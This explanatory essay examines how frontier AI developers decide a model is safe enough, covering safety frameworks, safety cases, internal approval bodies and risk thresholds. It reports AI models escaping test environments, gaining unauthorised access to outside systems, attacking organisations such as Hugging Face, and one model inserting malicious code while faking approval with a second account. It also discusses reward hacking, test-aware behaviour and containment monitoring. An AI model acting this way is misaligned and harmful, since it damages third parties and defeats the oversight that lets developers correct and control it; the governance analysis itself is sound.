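# How frontier AI developers judge their own safety, and what an independent judge would change

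## What is a developer deciding when it calls a model safe enough?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A model might also do serious damage by acting in ways nobody intended. So before a developer releases a new model, and sometimes before it trains one further, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough. Developers mostly make that decision themselves, under rules they wrote.

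A developer sets out the rules in a frontier safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. VentureBeat reported in September 2023 that the first version of Anthropic's policy used "catastrophic" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

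Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place or make a stronger argument. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is typical. A model reaches it once it can give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

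### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, which was called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state in advance which abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and stop scaling up if its models exceed those abilities before the protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover the limits, the protections, the tests that would give early warning, the company's readiness to pause, and accountability, including some assurance that the company would not change the policy "in a rushed or opaque way".

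Anthropic (2023) had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into safety levels modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A chess program was at the first level and the language models of the day were at the second. The third was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early autonomy, and Anthropic put off defining the fourth. The company called the policy its "current best guess".

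METR started with voluntary policies for practical reasons. Companies could adopt them quickly, people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree on what to test for, and regulators could later build on policies that had been tried. But METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It reworded that paragraph a month later, after readers worried that it meant the opposite.

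At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, and the number had more than doubled within that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Zhu (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026 in *Silent Revision*, a study of every public version of these documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai as having published none, which leaves outsiders unable to hold them to their own commitments. Its reviewers also told the French company Mistral to publish a full framework.

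### The safety case

A framework covers a whole company. To apply it to one model, somebody has to argue that the model is safe enough, and a formal argument of this kind is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. British nuclear engineers were the first to use the method formally, in 1965, and aviation, defence and carmaking adopted it later.

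An invented example shows the parts. A company wants to offer a new chat model to anyone with a free account.

1. The claim: released in this way, the model does not create an unacceptable risk that a novice will make a biological weapon.
2. The argument: novices fail at the laboratory work unless an expert helps them. A model that cannot give expert help adds little to the danger, and this model cannot give it.
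3. The evidence: the company ran a trial in which some novices had the model and others had only a search engine. Both groups did equally badly at planning the laboratory work.

A sceptical reader points out that the novices had the model for one afternoon and used it as it came. A more patient user, with better prompts and some software built around the model, might get much more out of it. Safety engineers call this a defeater, meaning a specific doubt that undermines a step in the case unless someone answers it. Here, the trial results may be accurate, but the step from "these novices got no help" to "the model cannot help" fails.

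The company could repeat the trial with better tools. It could also leave a margin for error. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tooling, and must write a new case once that margin runs out. Someone then has to decide whether the company's reply is good enough.

If the novices with the model had done well, the company might have added a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The argument would then be about residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. The developer assesses the risk again after each round of safeguards and, if it is still too high, adds more safeguards, holds the model back or recalls it.

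Buhl and colleagues ask a company to show both that it followed its own framework and that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. To show the second, the company must defend where it set each threshold.

In their summary, the developer typically writes the case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide. Later in the paper, however, the reviewer may be "an internal or external actor", so a company that reviews its own case can still claim to be using the method.

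Few safety cases of this kind exist for AI. Ziosi and colleagues found a few developers using them, but only for particular risks, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called them an "aspirational north star". Some safety engineers doubt that the AI versions should be called safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers mostly build the argument from tests on a finished model, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design. They warn of "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. That seems a fair worry about any safety case whose author wants the product released.

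### An estimate and a value judgement

The claim in the example contains the word "unacceptable", but no trial with novices can establish what is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk managers separate risk analysis, in which they estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, from risk evaluation, in which they decide whether to accept the risk.

Buhl and colleagues, as an illustration, set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. If the company's experts put the chance at one in a million, the model fails by a factor of ten. The same model would pass by a factor of ten, on the same evidence, if the limit were one in a hundred thousand. A promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels", the phrase in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), is incomplete until someone specifies the level.

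Virologists, security engineers and the people who trained the model can help estimate the risk because they know things that outsiders do not. Further testing can narrow their disagreements, though it is unclear how far it can do so for events that have never happened. But a virologist has no more authority than anyone else to decide how many deaths are worth risking for faster medical research or a better product. That decision depends on what the benefits are worth, who receives them and who would bear the harm, and most of those at risk do not work for the developer.

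The two steps overlap. Someone has to choose how large a margin to leave for error, and how to weigh a small chance of a pandemic together with a larger chance of costly cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to judge the whole model unacceptable. These are partly value judgements, though they come up during technical work. Thresholds make them harder to notice, because once a company has fixed a threshold, a test result looks like a simple pass or fail, and it is easy to forget that someone had to decide how much danger to accept.

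Deciding that a model is safe enough is different from deciding that it is worth going ahead with. In 2023, METR accepted that a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling because other companies' models posed an unacceptable danger. It asked such a developer to admit openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### Six powers

Calling a model safe enough therefore involves six separate powers. For the invented chat model they are:

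- setting the acceptance criterion, the rule for how much residual risk is tolerable, such as one in ten million a year;
- producing the evidence, which includes designing the trial and choosing how hard to push the model;
- writing the argument that leads from the trial to the claim;
- judging that argument, and with it the reply to the defeater;
- interpreting disputed wording, for instance whether help with a single laboratory step counts as "meaningful" help;
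- changing the rule, before the next model or in the middle of the dispute.

One company can hold all six. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the US regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers choose their own criteria. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's policy as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting".

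Outsiders take part in testing, but by invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising to use external evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising to do so "when available and feasible". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, told VentureBeat in 2023 that when one company both releases and tests a model, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". Anthropic's remedy was to require its own board to approve any change to the policy.

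The developer, almost by definition, writes the argument that its model is safe enough, and it can judge that argument too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees this process.

Interpretation matters because the thresholds and promises that METR collected contain so many vague words, such as *meaningful*, *significantly* and *sufficiently*. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. That is reasonable, but someone must then decide the hard cases, and by default that is the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

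Developers also change the rule often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Zhu traced individual commitments from one version to the next across seven companies. Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where a company had published an account of its revision, 64% of material changes could not be fully identified from that account, and for 30%, the account did not mention the kind of commitment involved.

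Zhu gives the example of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which originally read "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company later removed the figure, replaced the dates with "historical rates", and announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. The change gave the company more room to interpret its own threshold.

Zhu was the only human coder and used language models as a check, but the direction of change was the same when other models recoded a sample. The 75% excludes 173 commitments that companies added, and a framework can grow longer while its older promises weaken. Zhu draws no conclusion about the companies' motives.

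Legislators have begun to regulate some of these powers. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still writes its own.

### Review, audit and adjudication

When a company announces that outsiders have checked a model, it helps to ask which of the six powers those outsiders held.

In external review, people who cannot block a developer's decision comment on its safety argument, publicly or privately. They may find a reason to doubt the argument, but the company decides whether it matters. Embedded assessment goes deeper because the outsiders work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Embedded assessors help produce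 the evidence, but the company still judges whether the model is safe enough.

An audit is a formal opinion on whether a company's claims or practices meet a stated standard. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An audit's value depends on who set the standard. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can confirm that the company followed it, without asking whether that was enough. Zhu adds that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

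Independent adjudication is a binding decision on whether a safety case is adequate, made by a body that neither wrote the case nor gains from the result. Even the strongest forms of outside access now under discussion do not provide this. According to Charnock and colleagues, embedded assessors with a serious finding might follow no formal procedure, tell a senior employee, go to the board or another oversight body, or go to a government body. In each case the assessor hands the concern to somebody else instead of ruling on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a conditional slowdown or pause, but the Future of Life Institute observes that the proposals leave open who would adjudicate.

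An adjudicator would take over judging whether a model meets the company's safety rule. It would also do most of the interpreting, because applying a rule requires deciding what it means. The company could still set the acceptance criterion. If it also kept the power to change the rule, it could respond to an unfavorable ruling by amending the rule.

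## Who writes and approves the decision inside each company?

For now, the people who judge a developer's safety argument either work for the developer or sit on its board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee decide whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's leadership decides, though a committee of the board can delay a release. At Google DeepMind, governance bodies inside Google decide.

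### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic makes its main argument in a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers the risks of its models and the company's reasons for continuing. In version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic sets out how a report gets approved:

1. Staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks and draft the report.
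2. Colleagues comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.
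4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board and may not directly own Anthropic shares.

The board and the Trust therefore learn of an ordinary decision after the two executives have made it. A director who disagrees has to get the decision reversed, which is harder than withholding consent.

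The one exception is when marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers' models already pose, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report. The extra approvals make sense because the company would be accepting a high overall risk on the grounds that its own share is small.

But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major, though it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". So the officer, one of the two people who would otherwise make the final decision, probably also decides whether the board and the Trust get a vote. The directors and trustees could dispute that when they received the report, but the decision would already have been made.

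The officer's job is unusually broad. The officer interprets the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports that the company has broken it. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The policy has no rule for appointing or removing the officer. It also has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, so it is unclear whether the officer can block a decision the chief executive supports or only advise against it.

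### What the Trust can do about a risk report

In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust can also trigger an external review. Anthropic must get one when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Trust, the board, the chief executive or the officer can each declare that a report meets both conditions.

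These powers give the Trust information and can embarrass the company, but they do not let the Trust reject an ordinary report. The timing also limits how much an external review can influence the decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have ordinarily decided by then. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

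### Releases between reports

A risk report is separate from the decision to launch a model. It covers every model that is public on a chosen date, and some that only staff use, so many of the models in it will have been in use for months. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of those risks.

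The officer approves individual deployments. For some models that only staff use, the next risk report must explain how the company decided to deploy them and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Under the policy, the board approves a release only when the marginal-risk exception applies. That may be practical for a company that releases models often, but it means much of the formal review happens after the decisions are made.

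Employees provide another check, and at least 200 of them receive the full, unredacted report. All staff with regular clearance received it until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must be able to reach a board member. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes".

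Anthropic finds and publishes some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic prompting techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. An internal reviewer can spot lapses like these fairly easily because they depart from a written procedure.

Anthropic faced a harder decision in February 2026, when it had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a fuller argument about the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage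 anyway, as it had promised to do when it could no longer rely on those assessments alone. When test results are unclear, the outcome depends more on who is judging, and at Anthropic the same two people make these decisions.

### OpenAI's advisers and its leadership

OpenAI divides a release decision into a question about the model's abilities and a question about its safeguards. Staff first run automated tests and put the results in a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, uses this report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or having experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

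If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a safeguards report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release.

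Leadership has the final say, and the group is meant to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That guidance suits engineers fixing a product better than it suits a group that may need to recommend a long delay.

The group makes some decisions itself. When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the group decides, and a model outside the framework needs no safeguards report. The group also decides when to ask for deeper tests of a model that may be close to "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds.

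OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also requires staff to record in writing why the residual risk is acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is useful because someone can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on advice from external experts "as available and appropriate". The board of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, oversees these risks for European purposes.

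### The board committee that has delayed models

The Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes it as an independent board committee with authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when he was appointed. The other members announced in 2024 were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

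The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review.

This is the best evidence that a check inside one of these companies has held up a release. Kolter was describing his own committee, but he was testifying in court. The campaigners, who want the nonprofit to have more control, treat the testimony as limited evidence that it is trying to do its job. Asking for a delay is milder than refusing a release, and we can't tell from two delays how many other models deserved one. But the delays show that directors sometimes reviewed a model management wanted to release and asked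 management to wait.

### Safety cases before training

The Preparedness Framework deals mainly with release, and it requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. This focus on release began to look wrong in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. That summer, OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

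OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives scores for its results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff tested smaller ones. So management can stop work even at a considerable sacrifice to the company, though in this case it acted after models had already caused harm outside the company.

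On 28 September OpenAI went further and wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the safety case should cover.

Part of the case covers how the company trains the model to behave. Staff look for badly designed tasks that let a model score well without doing the work, and they track whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Another part covers containment, for which staff attack their own sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where models run code, and keep records that nobody can alter. The case also has to show that monitoring is sensitive enough to catch known kinds of misbehaviour.

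A second member of staff at OpenAI then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply to the report. For the invented chat model, the dissenter would be the person who pointed out that the novices had used it for only an afternoon.

The case next goes to the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. This gives the head of safety more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over release, because the group can only recommend. The research head will usually want the run to go ahead, so the other two vetoes probably matter more. To make the research head care about safety, OpenAI wants the managers responsible for a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

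Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check that it is valid. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole.

OpenAI calls these points initial guidelines, although the Wallstreetcn report presents them as requirements. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to adjust them, so a manager's veto was not yet a fixed right.

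### Reviews between stages

In November OpenAI extended the approach to the rest of a model's life cycle. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. The main protection during research is containment. Once staff start using the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by very large numbers of people.

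The review before staff use matters because a model can do damage without reaching a customer. OpenAI's own agents work with its code and research systems, so internal use can expose the company to a model's mistakes long before the public sees the model.

Some of OpenAI's new safeguards take effect without a manager's decision. Training takes place without an internet connection, and if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, a separate system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the September guidelines, a training run should also pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

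In August the rule still depended on staff, who had 30 minutes to show that an alert about a critical security breach was false. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. Automatic stops make it less likely that staff with a deadline will be talked out of pausing. However, they only catch what the monitors can detect, and somebody at the company still decides when to resume.

### Google DeepMind's internal councils

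Google DeepMind built safety cases into its Frontier Safety Framework before OpenAI brought them into training. The February 2025 version required staff to develop safeguards and a safety case together once a model reached a threshold for dangerous misuse. Google could make the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body found the case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that might greatly speed up AI research.

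Google DeepMind's 2025 framework named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. On paper, this is a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory group, because a model can't be released until its safety case is found adequate. But all three councils belong to Google. The frameworks Meta and Microsoft published in February 2025 also kept the final decision inside the company, with senior managers.

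### How independent are the checks?

The table lists who makes each kind of decision and what people outside management can do about it. The Google DeepMind row is based on the company's 2025 framework.

| Decision | Who takes it | Power outside management |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust hear afterwards; the Trust can request an external review |
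| Anthropic: report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Board and Trust must approve it too | Either can refuse |
| OpenAI: release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board committee can delay it |
| OpenAI: frontier training run | Senior managers, each with a veto | Board committee can read the safety case |
| Google DeepMind: release of a model past a misuse threshold | Internal governance body | Named councils are all internal |

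The people who know most about a model are usually employees, who have access and expertise but whose company pays them and can change their jobs. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. The reorganisation may have changed little if the same people continued the same work. Even so, a company can break up an internal check, which it could not do to a regulator. OpenAI has also dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defend their conduct and argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

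Directors are in a better position to refuse, because they do not report to the chief executive. OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger than Anthropic's here, because its committee reviews major models before release and has obtained delays, while Anthropic's board and Trust have no vote on an ordinary risk report. Anthropic's trustees could in principle replace directors who let management take too many risks, but that is a slow way to deal with a single model.

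OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, and the committee can act only on the information it receives. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees warned top executives about weak security months before the models escaped, and that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule. The committee was also supposed to have regular contact with the safety and security teams, which could give such a warning another way to reach the board.

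## How much risk do the companies say they will accept?

The executives or directors who approve a model need a rule for how much risk is too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have such a rule, but none includes a probability.

### The wording of the rules

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safeguards for a model at the High threshold must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff set a pass mark for each safeguard, which could be a number, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter has to block. But OpenAI doesn't say how much risk would remain if every safeguard passed, or how much would be too much. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, the blogger ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance and so weren't much of a commitment.

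OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May 2026, uses different wording. Residual risk must now stay within "acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It faced that situation with Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This approach is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but it covers only what a model can do and leaves open how much residual risk is acceptable.

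Anthropic's policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about each of four threats. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer needs a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, the developer has to argue that its models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Once AI can automate research, the argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

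These standards are demanding and fairly specific about who has to be stopped. However, they are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay its own work until it has a strong argument, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. If its competitors can all make strong arguments, it promises to match their precautions.

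Otherwise, Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A model could therefore pose a considerable risk and still be approved. The policy doesn't specify how much benefit would justify how much risk, or whose benefits count. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier at all, a much broader subject than the benefits of one model.

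*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends the change on balance. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has the plainest test, which is that the safety case must be "adequate".

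### How bad and how likely

The frameworks contain some numbers, but most of them describe the size of the harm. In its governance framework, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Staff can use that definition to decide which events to study, but it doesn't specify how likely such an event would have to be before the company held a model back.

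An engineer designing a flood barrier has the same problem. If the government tells her only that a flood killing 50 people counts as a disaster, she can't decide how high to build the barrier. She also needs to know whether it may fail once in a hundred years or once in ten thousand.

OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it has not published a limit on how probable it will allow those harms to be.

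| Framework | Rule for going ahead | Harm it is concerned with | Tolerable likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk within "acceptable levels" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None stated |
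| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Benefits justify the risks; a "strong argument" in some circumstances | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Safety case is "adequate" | Severe harm | None stated |

OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm differ at least twentyfold in the number of deaths involved, and Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning instead of adopting a figure from a statute. Two companies that each call a risk low may therefore be referring to quite different events.

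Some Google DeepMind researchers think a company shouldn't decide which harms count as severe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues write that human extinction clearly counts and everyday harms don't, but that society should decide the cases in between, based on how much risk it is collectively willing to tolerate. If society should decide how bad a harm has to be, it should probably also decide how likely that harm is allowed to be.

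### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic has published the fullest account of how a company applies rules like these. Its second *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic assigns each threat a level expressed in words.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
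| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low, by METR's account | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, since corrected to low | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Cyberattacks have no row because Anthropic's policy does not treat them as a separate threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, points out that cyber incidents still account for more of the changes in the report than anything else.

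The misalignment level rose because of these incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a contractor's test environment mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, with the usual safeguards off, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In the most serious case, according to ai.rud.is, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

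Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. It kept that level for its next model in the *System Card* (2026) it published in September. The company had asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review its draft against internal messages and documents. According to that review, senior staff had argued both for and against raising the level. The decision was cautious, but a verbal scale leaves so much discretion that people looking at the same incidents and argument could defend either label.

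The risk level for automated research is harder to trace. ai.rud.is describes it as unchanged at "low", but METR (2026) describes the February report's conclusion as "very low", so the level seems to have risen at some point in between. METR reviewed that report and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic clearly has less confidence in the level now. Its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

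Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons between the two reports. It had set the threshold at AI that could "significantly help" the people it was worried about, and it now sets it at AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help the people it is worried about, but judges that the models fall short of the new threshold.

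### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic itself found the mistake that led to its correction on known weapons. It runs classifiers, separate filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

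A software setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so nobody was warned. The companies that supplied the contractors were responsible for vetting them, and many could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for dangerous behaviour.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another of its models search all the messages people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from authorised testing. Staff read the 62, along with a sample of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon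 would take sustained help.

Even so, Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", although it published a rating of "very low" at the time. The February report did not cover the contractor platforms. The company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere without its knowledge.

Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but the episode is awkward for anyone who relies on these levels. The February assessment was wrong about a basic fact, whether the filters were on, and judging the model's abilities more carefully would not have corrected that error.

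### A product of words

The misalignment section also shows what sort of calculation lies behind a level. Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. Each part then has the same form:

risk = chance that the problem exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

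The risk is a product of probabilities, but Anthropic describes them in words instead of numbers. It considers severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

Two readers can accept every sentence in the argument and still reach estimates of expected harm that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance and an 80% success rate for the safeguards. She multiplies 0.01 by 0.2 and counts 0.2% of the possible harm. Another reader takes them to mean 5% and 60%, so he multiplies 0.05 by 0.4 and counts 2%.

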